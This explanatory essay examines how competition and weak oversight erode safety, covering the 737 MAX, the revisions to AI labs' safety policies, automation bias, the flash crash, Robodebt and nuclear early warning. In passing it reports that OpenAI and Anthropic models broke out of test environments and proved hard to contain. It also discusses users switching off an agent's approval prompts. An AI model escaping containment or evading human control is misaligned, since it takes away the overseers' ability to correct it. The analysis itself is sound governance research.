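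On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 gave a reading about 21 degrees too high. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 the same failure brought down Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, killing 157 people.

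In its 2020 report, a committee of the US House of Representatives put the pressure to compete with the A320neo first among its explanations. The evidence is strong for two of the steps. Boeing chose a modified 737 because it was losing a large customer, and it resisted simulator training because that would have made the plane harder to sell against Airbus.

Competitive pressure is a weaker explanation for the fatal design choice. The MAX already had two of the sensors, and Boeing's tanker aircraft for the US Air Force used a version of MCAS that compared both. Doing the same on the MAX would have saved hundreds of lives at little cost in parts, although a warning that the sensors disagreed might have required more training. The FAA had also handed much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents in that role reported possible undue pressure.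 Airbus faced the same competition without a comparable failure. The rivalry explains why Boeing was in a hurry, but the two crashes also resulted from poor engineering and weak oversight.

Aviation also had a way to stop the harm. Within days of the second crash, regulators around the world grounded every MAX. The planes stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months while Boeing changed the software and the FAA imposed simulator training. An industry whose accidents kill a few hundred people at a time can learn from the first or second one. Governance failure can cause a catastrophe on the scale of a million deaths only if the first accident is very large or people ignore earlier warnings.

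### What AI companies promise

The US has no federal law regulating AI models (*'They're playing with our lives'*, The Straits Times, 2026), so the leading American developers mostly write their own rules for dangerous systems and can change them.

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs how it tests and protects its most capable models. The policy now allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI said that if it did so, it would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

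Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause, which does allow one careless firm to lower standards at other firms. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 100, two companies with such a clause score 80, and a third releases a dangerous system with a score of 30. The first two could then both drop to 31 and still be more protective than the third. Without the third company's release, neither would have grounds to lower its safeguards.

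The condition about overall risk is reasonable for some dangers but not for others. If a rival's system already gives anyone detailed help with a cyberattack, a second system that gives the same help may add little harm. But a rival's carelessness does not make OpenAI's own model less likely to escape control. Those two risks add up, so a rival's careless release is a reason for more care. It also matters who makes the assessment. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject its safety advisers' recommendations, with oversight from a committee of the board.

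Only a competitor's behaviour can trigger the clause, so competition is clearly the reason for it. The clause permits the company to weaken a safeguard, but the safeguard weakens only when the company uses that permission.

Google makes a similar reservation, but one that can apply before any rival has released anything. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company argued that some precautions lose much of their value to society unless all the relevant developers take them, and said that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The reasoning is sound for precautions such as protecting a model from theft, because thieves can turn to the least protected company. But if every company waits for the others, nobody adopts the precaution.

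### From a duty to pause to a freedom to pause

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, made the most binding commitments and later weakened them the most. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy originally defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each level would require. Anthropic committed to pausing if a model reached a level before the protections were ready. The table shows how the commitment changed.

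| Version | What Anthropic committed to on pausing |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | A temporary halt to training if capabilities outran its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks acceptable |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general duty to pause; published safety goals and risk reports instead |
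| 3.1, April 2026 | As in 3.0, with a clarification that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit |
| 3.4, July 2026 (current) | The same structure as 3.0, including an appendix of commitments related to competitors |

PC Gamer quotes the original wording of Anthropic's scaling policy, under which the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to go ahead without adequate measures. In April 2026 Anthropic spelled out that it was free to pause, which any company can do without a policy.

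After the change, according to *Time* magazine in February 2026, Anthropic still promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its caution would therefore depend on its lead, much as in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues. If two developers are level, or neither knows who is ahead, the promise to delay may never apply. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the appendix on competitors introduced in version 3.0.

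In a statement quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to The Straits Times, the company argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would come to dominate the industry and make it less safe overall. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that blaming competitive pressure is an oversimplification, but one that "doesn't seem wrong".

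This account leaves out that the thresholds had become hard to apply. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic published its conclusion that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. A policy that depends on a measurement nobody can make reliably would need rewriting even if the company had no competitors.

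A monopoly, however, could have resolved the doubt by waiting. The argument that worse companies would take over depends on those companies existing. The case is therefore close to the best kind of evidence for competitive pressure, because a firm that publicly believed in a precaution gave it up and named its rivals as a reason. But Anthropic has an interest in that explanation, which is more flattering than a wish for revenue, and the public cannot know whether it would have kept the old promise if doing so had required a real sacrifice.

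Some of the smaller revisions look more like normalisation of deviance. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, saying this would prevent rushed, poorer tests. It also found that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish a required safety buffer, and it changed the policy to acknowledge that. It judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk.

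In May 2025 the company narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning skilled employees who might steal a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to.

Each revision has a sensible defence. Few organisations can stop a determined and skilled insider, and a three-day delay is trivial. But each O-ring decision also had a sensible defence. Anthropic publishes its changes, which gives some protection because outsiders can see their combined effect. NASA's reviews were on record too, though mostly for people who had already accepted the previous exception. The timing of the insider change could reflect competition or the firm's ordinary wish to meet its own standard by launch day.

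### Deadlines, and what employees say about them

The time companies allow for testing is better evidence of what they actually do than their policies are. OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the safety tests into a single week, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

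In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to evaluate new models, after allowing several months for GPT-4. People familiar with the work blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI pointed to automated tests that took less time. Both explanations may be right, and comparing what the short tests miss with what the long ones found would help distinguish them. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

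Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew far more attention. Coxon had spent three years working on the first stage of model training, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly, and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also said that they cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by MPR News. Neither company replied immediately.

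Coxon's accusation was narrower than the headlines suggested. He called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, but not fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He said his colleagues understood the danger but carried on because they expected everyone else to be less responsible. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast competitors, but he feared for the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also described what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pressing ahead.

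That makes his account good evidence of motive, but it offers little evidence about how any particular safeguard was weakened. He gave up Anthropic shares to speak, leaving two months before they would have vested, although he still held a stake in OpenAI. Four months is also a short time to see how a company behaves when a warning threatens a launch.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, though he considered the risk from current models low. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. His reply puts less emphasis on competition, since a slower pace would help only if it gave researchers time to find a plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*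 (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, puts more weight on developers' behaviour. He argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on choices such as how carefully they train a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

Concern among employees had spread by November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. It reported that many employees no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, after tests in which the models proved hard to contain or control. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and employees at more than one company thought their leaders did not understand how severe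 the risks were.

An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson added that Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training on a recent model to allow more security work.

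The sources are anonymous, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. But their number makes it unlikely that they reflect only a few discontented people. They mostly describe what they fear executives will do. At the time of the report, the companies were withholding the models, which is the opposite of dropping a safeguard. The employees' evidence concerns both pathways, since they fear that nobody will be able to control the models and that managers will release them anyway.

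### When a company accepts a cost

Competition does not always override caution, and developers sometimes slow down or give up a capability voluntarily. In August 2026, OpenAI halted the training of its latest models for two weeks and resumed under tighter controls, according to The Straits Times. Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments that summer.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next model by six weeks to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delay to the release, while *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) describes a delay to training. The difference matters because a company that postpones only the release can keep using and improving the model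 internally. Amodei said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

Six weeks is a real concession in a close race, but investors did not treat it as a loss. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares jumped on the news. The price could have risen for other reasons, such as a hint that a powerful product was coming. But if investors were rewarding the delay, competition for their money favoured caution, an effect that the simple race models leave out. Nolan also notes that Anthropic was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates, so it had a reputation to repair. The delay shows that the company can still stop without a rule that compels it to. However, Amodei will now judge for himself in January whether the progress is good enough, and the old rule was meant to keep that decision from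 depending on his judgement alone.

The Chinese developer Moonshot gave up some capability rather than delay a release. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. The method matters because Moonshot later published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Anyone with the weights can run the model without its developer's filters and can often train it to stop refusing requests, but adding knowledge that the model never learned is harder.

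Moonshot took this precaution despite competing with other Chinese laboratories and with American companies that had stronger models. But the commercial sacrifice was probably small, because few paying customers choose a model for its skill at cyberattacks. A developer worried about foreign regulators or its reputation might have made the same choice out of self-interest alone. Removing a skill that buyers wanted, such as writing software, would have been a harder test of whether a company will put safety ahead of its competitive position.

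## How decisions pass from people to AI systems

Organisations that use AI have a person check what a system recommends before anyone acts on it, but this safeguard tends to weaken in stages. Delegation means letting an AI system make, or effectively determine, a decision that a person used to make. It can be well advanced while the organisation's rules still require a person to decide.

### From advice to dependence

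Suppose a bank receives 2,400 loan applications a day. Sixty officers decide 40 each, spending 12 minutes per application. The bank then buys an AI system that recommends accepting or refusing each applicant. Competition affects how soon it does this. At first the officers make up their own minds and use the recommendation as a second opinion, so their decisions may well get better.

Next, the advice becomes the default. The recommendation now appears when an officer opens the file, and anyone who disagrees with it has to write a justification. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that people agree with a system more readily if they see its answer before forming their own. The bank makes the change because officers work faster when they start from the recommendation, and a rival has begun to promise same-day answers.

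In the third stage, reviewers are still allowed to disagree with the system but lack the time or skill to do so. The bank keeps only ten officers, who each review 240 applications a day and spend two minutes on each one. If the system is wrong 2% of the time, it makes 48 mistakes a day. Officers with 12 minutes per application might have caught 36 of them. If officers with two minutes catch only 12, the number of wrong decisions that reach customers triples, from 12 to 36. The bank can still truthfully tell its regulator that a person approves every loan. It also saves 50 salaries, while a competitor that keeps all its officers has to recover their cost from its customers.

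Mitchell and colleagues describe something similar among people who supervise AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps. An agent asks for permission so often that its user stops paying attention to the requests, which is known as approval fatigue. The user also has to follow a long, fast stream of plans and actions, and may be unable to find out why the agent chose them.

Then the bank drops the review. Officers accept 99.5% of the system's recommendations, so managers conclude that the check is a formality. But the rate could be that high either because the system is excellent or because the officers have stopped checking. Managers could find out by slipping known errors into the queue, but that would take time, and the rival now answers within seconds. If we judge governance failure by whether people knowingly gave up a safeguard, the earlier cut from 60 officers to ten matters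 more than ending the review, which had mostly stopped working by then.

Finally, the bank loses the ability to take the decision back. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in 1983 as an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, although they are expected to take over when it fails. In *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) reported some evidence of this problem from 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. When the doctors worked without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The comparison was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. Competition makes such a loss harder to reverse, because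 a bank that wanted its 60 officers back would have to pay to recruit and train them while its rivals avoided that expense.

### How readily people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make a person doubt it. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s, in research on aircraft cockpits. In their best-known experiment, published with Mark Burdick in 1999, 80 students performed a simplified flying task. All had gauges that were always accurate, and some also had an automated aid that prompted them to respond to events. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it 65% of the time.

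Doctors make the same kind of mistake with language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in 2025, in which 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. This group chose the right main diagnosis 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

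Those averages include the three cases in which both groups saw sound advice. If the errors lowered accuracy only in the cases where they appeared, accuracy in those cases fell by about 29 percentage points. The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have done better without the model.

Experience helps only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They were shown suggested ratings that they thought came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

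| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

An error rate of 12 in 40 is much higher than a hospital would knowingly tolerate, and radiologists who saw that many errors in their daily work might learn to distrust the product. They would have far less chance to learn this from a system that is wrong once in a thousand cases.

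Other studies find little or no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online crowd workers, who are paid by the task and had no stake in the answers. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field, and three other studies with such experts found only weak signs of it. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to check. Lack of incentive cannot be the whole explanation, because the Pakistani doctors and the radiologists were also experts doing familiar work, though no real patient depended on their answers.

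In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written by doctors with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier was barely better than chance at telling the two sets apart. This is good evidence that the doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments, but a doctor can write an independent note and still miss a mistake in what the chatbot reported.

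The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, as the bank's written justification would. Time pressure may also increase automation bias, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of the bias in pathology, notes that earlier findings conflict. Either way, even a sceptical officer with two minutes will miss errors that take ten minutes to find.

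### Trading at machine speed

Competition pushed financial markets through all these stages long before language models. In a 2015 paper on the high-frequency trading arms race, Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim measured how long small price differences lasted between two investments that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. The median fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to seven in 2011. A person needs around 200 milliseconds to react to even a simple signal, so a firm that required a trader to approve each purchase would have missed nearly all of these opportunities. The profit available on each one hardly changed, even as firms spent more and more to reach it first.

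On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, with prices already falling, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 stock index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The two US market regulators later reported that the company had made a sale at least as large in the previous 12 months. That sale was done partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time, and it took more than five hours. This time the company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, and it finished in about 20 minutes.

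The program treated high volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. But much of the volume came from high-frequency traders (firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second) passing the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings, according to the regulators' report as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The futures fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange that ran the market, described a final drop of 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second.

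The exchange's computers then automatically paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied, and the futures gained 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. Shares in individual companies, which traded in many places with no common pause, took longer to recover. In 20 minutes, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% above or below those of moments earlier.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, used records of every trade in the futures to work out who had done what. They concluded that the high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last available offers ahead of slower traders. In a later version, they add that these firms' programs kept to their usual trading pattern as prices fell.

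After the crash of October 1987, American exchanges introduced circuit breakers, rules that halt trading after a large fall. The 2010 fall was too small to trigger the market-wide ones. Within weeks regulators approved trading pauses for shares in individual large companies that moved 10% in five minutes, and they later replaced these with limits on how far a price could move. These limits halted trading more than 1,200 times on 24 August 2015, which made it harder for traders to work out what many funds were worth.

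The case is strong evidence that competition can remove people from decisions completely, and that the resulting system can fail even when every part works as designed. It does little to show that such failures become catastrophes, since Kirilenko and colleagues think flash crashes probably do little lasting damage to how markets allocate resources. But the pause worked under favourable conditions, because a single exchange controlled all trading in the contract and a five-second stop harmed nobody. A network of hospitals could not suspend treatment in the same way while its managers looked for a fault, and armies may not trust an enemy to pause.

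### Two governments without a rival

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used a calculation simple enough to do by hand. Welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office recorded income by the year. Before the scheme, staff asked employers for payslips when the two did not match. Under the scheme, a computer divided the annual income by 26 and used the result as the person's income for every fortnight. Anyone who disagreed had to prove the figure wrong, sometimes with payslips several years old.

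For example, a student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and correctly report no income for the other half. Averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, so the student wrongly appears to have lied about income in the 13 fortnights without work and to owe money for each.

The government had expected large savings, and the number of cases it pursued rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. In 2021 the Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called the scheme "crude and cruel" in its 2023 report. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for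 debts.

In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the social services department advised that the method did not fit the law. The commission found that the proposal put to the cabinet left out this advice. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled against debts based on averaging. The government did not appeal these rulings, as an appeal would have risked a binding decision, and it kept applying the method to everyone else.

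In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. From 2013 it scored applications for the risk of error or fraud using a statistical model that adjusted itself as it processed more cases. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials received no explanation of why the model had scored a family as risky, which made it hard for them to disagree with it. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the model's use of Dutch citizenship as an indicator was discriminatory.

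Parents who had made a small mistake, such as a missing signature, often had to repay a whole year's benefit, which could come to tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month. At the time, the government estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected, but it has since recognised more than 40,000 as victims.

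The Dutch case is weaker evidence about automated judgement than Robodebt. Officials chose many of the families themselves, by investigating all the clients of a childcare agency they suspected. The demand for full repayment came from a strict reading of the law, which the country's highest administrative court upheld until 2019. The inquiry blamed ministers, parliament and judges as well as the tax authority. In 2017, one of the authority's legal advisers wrote that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow the advice.

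The Australian department had a savings target, and Dutch politicians were demanding tougher action on fraud after a scandal over false claims. Neither government was competing for customers, so competition is not necessary for this kind of failure, and an agreement between rivals to slow down would not have prevented either case. Any pressure to put speed or savings ahead of careful checking can have the same effect.

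Both cases also show how automation changes the scale of a mistake. A careless official who misreads payslips harms only the people whose files they handle, and other officials may do better, but a mistaken rule in a computer affects everyone it covers. The victims in these cases had little money or influence, so lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament had to work for years to stop the harm.

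### Is adoption slow where mistakes are costly?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that organisations will give up control so easily. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, and most slowly where errors have serious consequences. They had examined about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, partly because complicated models fail in ways that testing misses. For example, a widely sold tool for predicting sepsis based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis. It looked accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals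 used it.

They also think firms have a commercial reason to keep control, because a badly supervised system makes too many errors to be profitable. Their example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as the most cautious of four companies, pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They argue that companies race to the bottom on safety, as American steamboat operators and meatpackers once did, when the harm from accidents falls on others, and that regulators can correct this industry by industry. They leave military AI out of the argument.

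They do not defend keeping a human in the loop, though. They write that a rule requiring a person to approve every action usually turns the person into a rubber stamp or loses out to "a less safe solution". They prefer audits, monitoring that calls in a person when something looks wrong, and automatic brakes like those introduced after the flash crash.

The two welfare scandals expose a gap in this argument. Slow adoption of advanced methods did not protect people from Robodebt, which used only division. The department that ran it also did not bear the consequences of its errors, at least until the courts intervened. Narayanan and Kapoor's own explanation of past races covers such cases, but the outcome then depends on whether regulators and courts act in time, and under governance failure they may not.

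By November 2026 their emphasis had changed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on the technology. But the 2025 essay held that keeping control would not require drastic policy interventions, while the new one says that adapting to AI "will require dramatic institutional change". They describe resilience, society's ability to withstand failures, as the most neglected defence against AI risks. This brings them closer to people who worry about governance failure, since both now expect much to depend on institutions that need reform.

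Reports from businesses partly support the claim that adoption is slow. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) found that most companies had not yet worked out how to turn their employees' use of AI into gains for the whole firm. Banks were holding back partly because they might be liable if an agent bought something a customer did not want. One consultant told Peck that anyone who might be liable "is just stopping the activity". But Peck also reported growing pressure from boards, and a recruiter said that some companies were replacing 20 to 30% of their top executives for failing to adapt to AI. Recruiters profit from such changes, so the figure may be too high. If it is roughly right, the new executives will know that managers can lose their jobs for being too cautious about AI.

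In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick (2026) describes a similar split within companies. Executives told him that a few teams of two or three people had become ten to a hundred times more productive, while the organisations around them struggled to cope. When small teams move faster than the legal department, they can delegate a lot to AI before the company as a whole has decided anything.

The most detailed figures on unsupervised agents come from Anthropic, which sells AI agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, users must approve each action. New users turned off all approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets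 this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because an agent left alone for longer goes wrong more often.

The same study looked at nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% looked irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. Human involvement was 87% for the simplest tasks but 67% for the most complex, where mistakes were hardest to spot. This may be because nobody can approve hundreds of steps one by one. A language model made these classifications from data that did not include any later review.

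Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, and each instruction set off about ten actions on average. The agent did more per instruction for users who seemed to know more about the task. This pattern fits a judgement about what is safe to hand over better than it fits simple dependence on the agent. The study left out sessions that ran without a user present. Anthropic says these are a substantial share of activity, and supervision is likely to be weakest in them.

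These figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the present more than their view of where things are heading. Most recorded actions were minor and reversible, and about half were in software engineering, where a bad change is often easy to undo. But users gave up approving actions as they gained experience, without waiting for anyone to establish that this was safe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action of an agent that works through many steps. It recommends that people decide at chosen points, depending on how risky and reversible an action is, and that agents that have proved reliable get more freedom. A company in a hurry could follow that advice badly by counting a reviewer's routine approvals as proof that an agent is reliable, as the bank did.

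### When the machine is the better judge

Delegation can also save lives. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable more than half a million people a year in the United States. If an AI system makes fewer such errors than doctors do, insisting on a doctor's judgement also leads to avoidable deaths and disabilities.

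An early trial suggested that when a doctor works with an AI model, the doctor can be the weaker of the two. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave written cases to 50 American doctors. Those who could use a language model had a median score of 76%, barely above the 74% of those who could not. The model working alone had a median of 92%, as *AI Outperforms AI-Assisted Doctors in Diagnostic Reasoning* also reports. The doctors had access to better answers but often did not use them, which is the opposite mistake to automation bias. Written cases leave out examining a patient and deciding which facts matter, so the result doesn't show that the model could have replaced the doctors. Models have also improved a great deal since. In another field, Kapoor and colleagues already regard self-driving cars as safer than human drivers, and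 criticise resistance to them.

An AI system that makes fewer fatal errors than people on average can still increase the risk of catastrophe, because a system that everyone uses can fail everywhere at once. Suppose that doctors at 1,000 hospitals make ten fatal errors per hospital each year, or 10,000 in all. A shared AI system would reduce that to four per hospital, but each year there would be a 1% chance that it develops a hidden fault that kills another 200 people at each hospital, or 200,000 in all. Delegation would reduce expected deaths from 10,000 to 6,000 a year, but it would also create the risk of a disaster that independent doctors would be very unlikely to cause.

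Hospitals could keep most of the benefit and reduce that danger by using systems from different developers and having staff regularly practise working without any of them. Both precautions would cost money every year, even in years when no fault appeared, and a hospital competing on price would be tempted to cut them.

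## Military and nuclear decisions made at machine speed

People can appeal a wrong decision about a loan or a welfare payment, and a five-second pause in trading stopped the flash crash, but a government that believes nuclear missiles are on their way cannot rely on an appeal or a pause. War is therefore where delegating decisions to AI could most directly cause mass death. Nuclear weapons could kill tens of millions of people within hours, and the AI involved would not have to be very capable or disobey anyone.

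A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. Suppose the defender needs five minutes to detect the launch, five to judge whether the alarm is real, and five to get its own missiles into the air. Its leader then has 15 minutes to decide. If the missile comes from a submarine near the coast and arrives in 15 minutes, the leader has no time. An AI system that completed detection, assessment and launch in five minutes would give the leader ten minutes, but would leave the staff less time to question its assessment.

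The US president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons (Brookings, *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control*, 2020). A president who waits too long may lose the missiles and command posts needed to hit back, while one who launches on a false alarm starts a nuclear war. Each side knows that the other faces the same choice, which gives both a reason to strike first in a crisis. A president with two minutes and no independent evidence might still approve the launch personally, but that approval would be little more than a formality.

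### Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites signalled that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker near Moscow. His job was to report attacks to his superiors, who would advise the leadership on whether to strike back. Tensions were high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

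Petrov reported a malfunction. He reasoned that an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar did not confirm the launches. He also knew that the satellite system had gone into service before its engineers had fixed all its faults. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected off high clouds had triggered the false alarm.

Judging whether an alarm is real requires knowledge from outside the warning system, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a system raises a false alarm once every 1,000 days and detects 99% of real attacks. If the chance of an attack on a given day is one in 100,000, about 99% of its alarms are false. If leaders in a crisis believe the chance is one in 100, they should conclude that the same alarm is 91% likely to be real. The alarm becomes much more convincing when a mistake would do the most harm, even though the sensors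 are no more accurate.

Petrov may not have prevented a war single-handedly, since his superiors might also have waited for radar to confirm the attack. He later said he had been about 50-50 that night on whether the warning was real, so another officer could easily have passed it on. People can also wrongly overrule a machine. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

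### The dead hand

Less than two years after Petrov's alarm, the Soviet Union put Perimeter, better known in the West as the "dead hand", into service. It was meant to ensure retaliation even if an American strike killed the country's leaders. The journalist David Hoffman described how it worked in *The Dead Hand* (2009). In a crisis, the leadership would switch it on. If the system then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the military command, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners had considered a version without the officers but rejected it.

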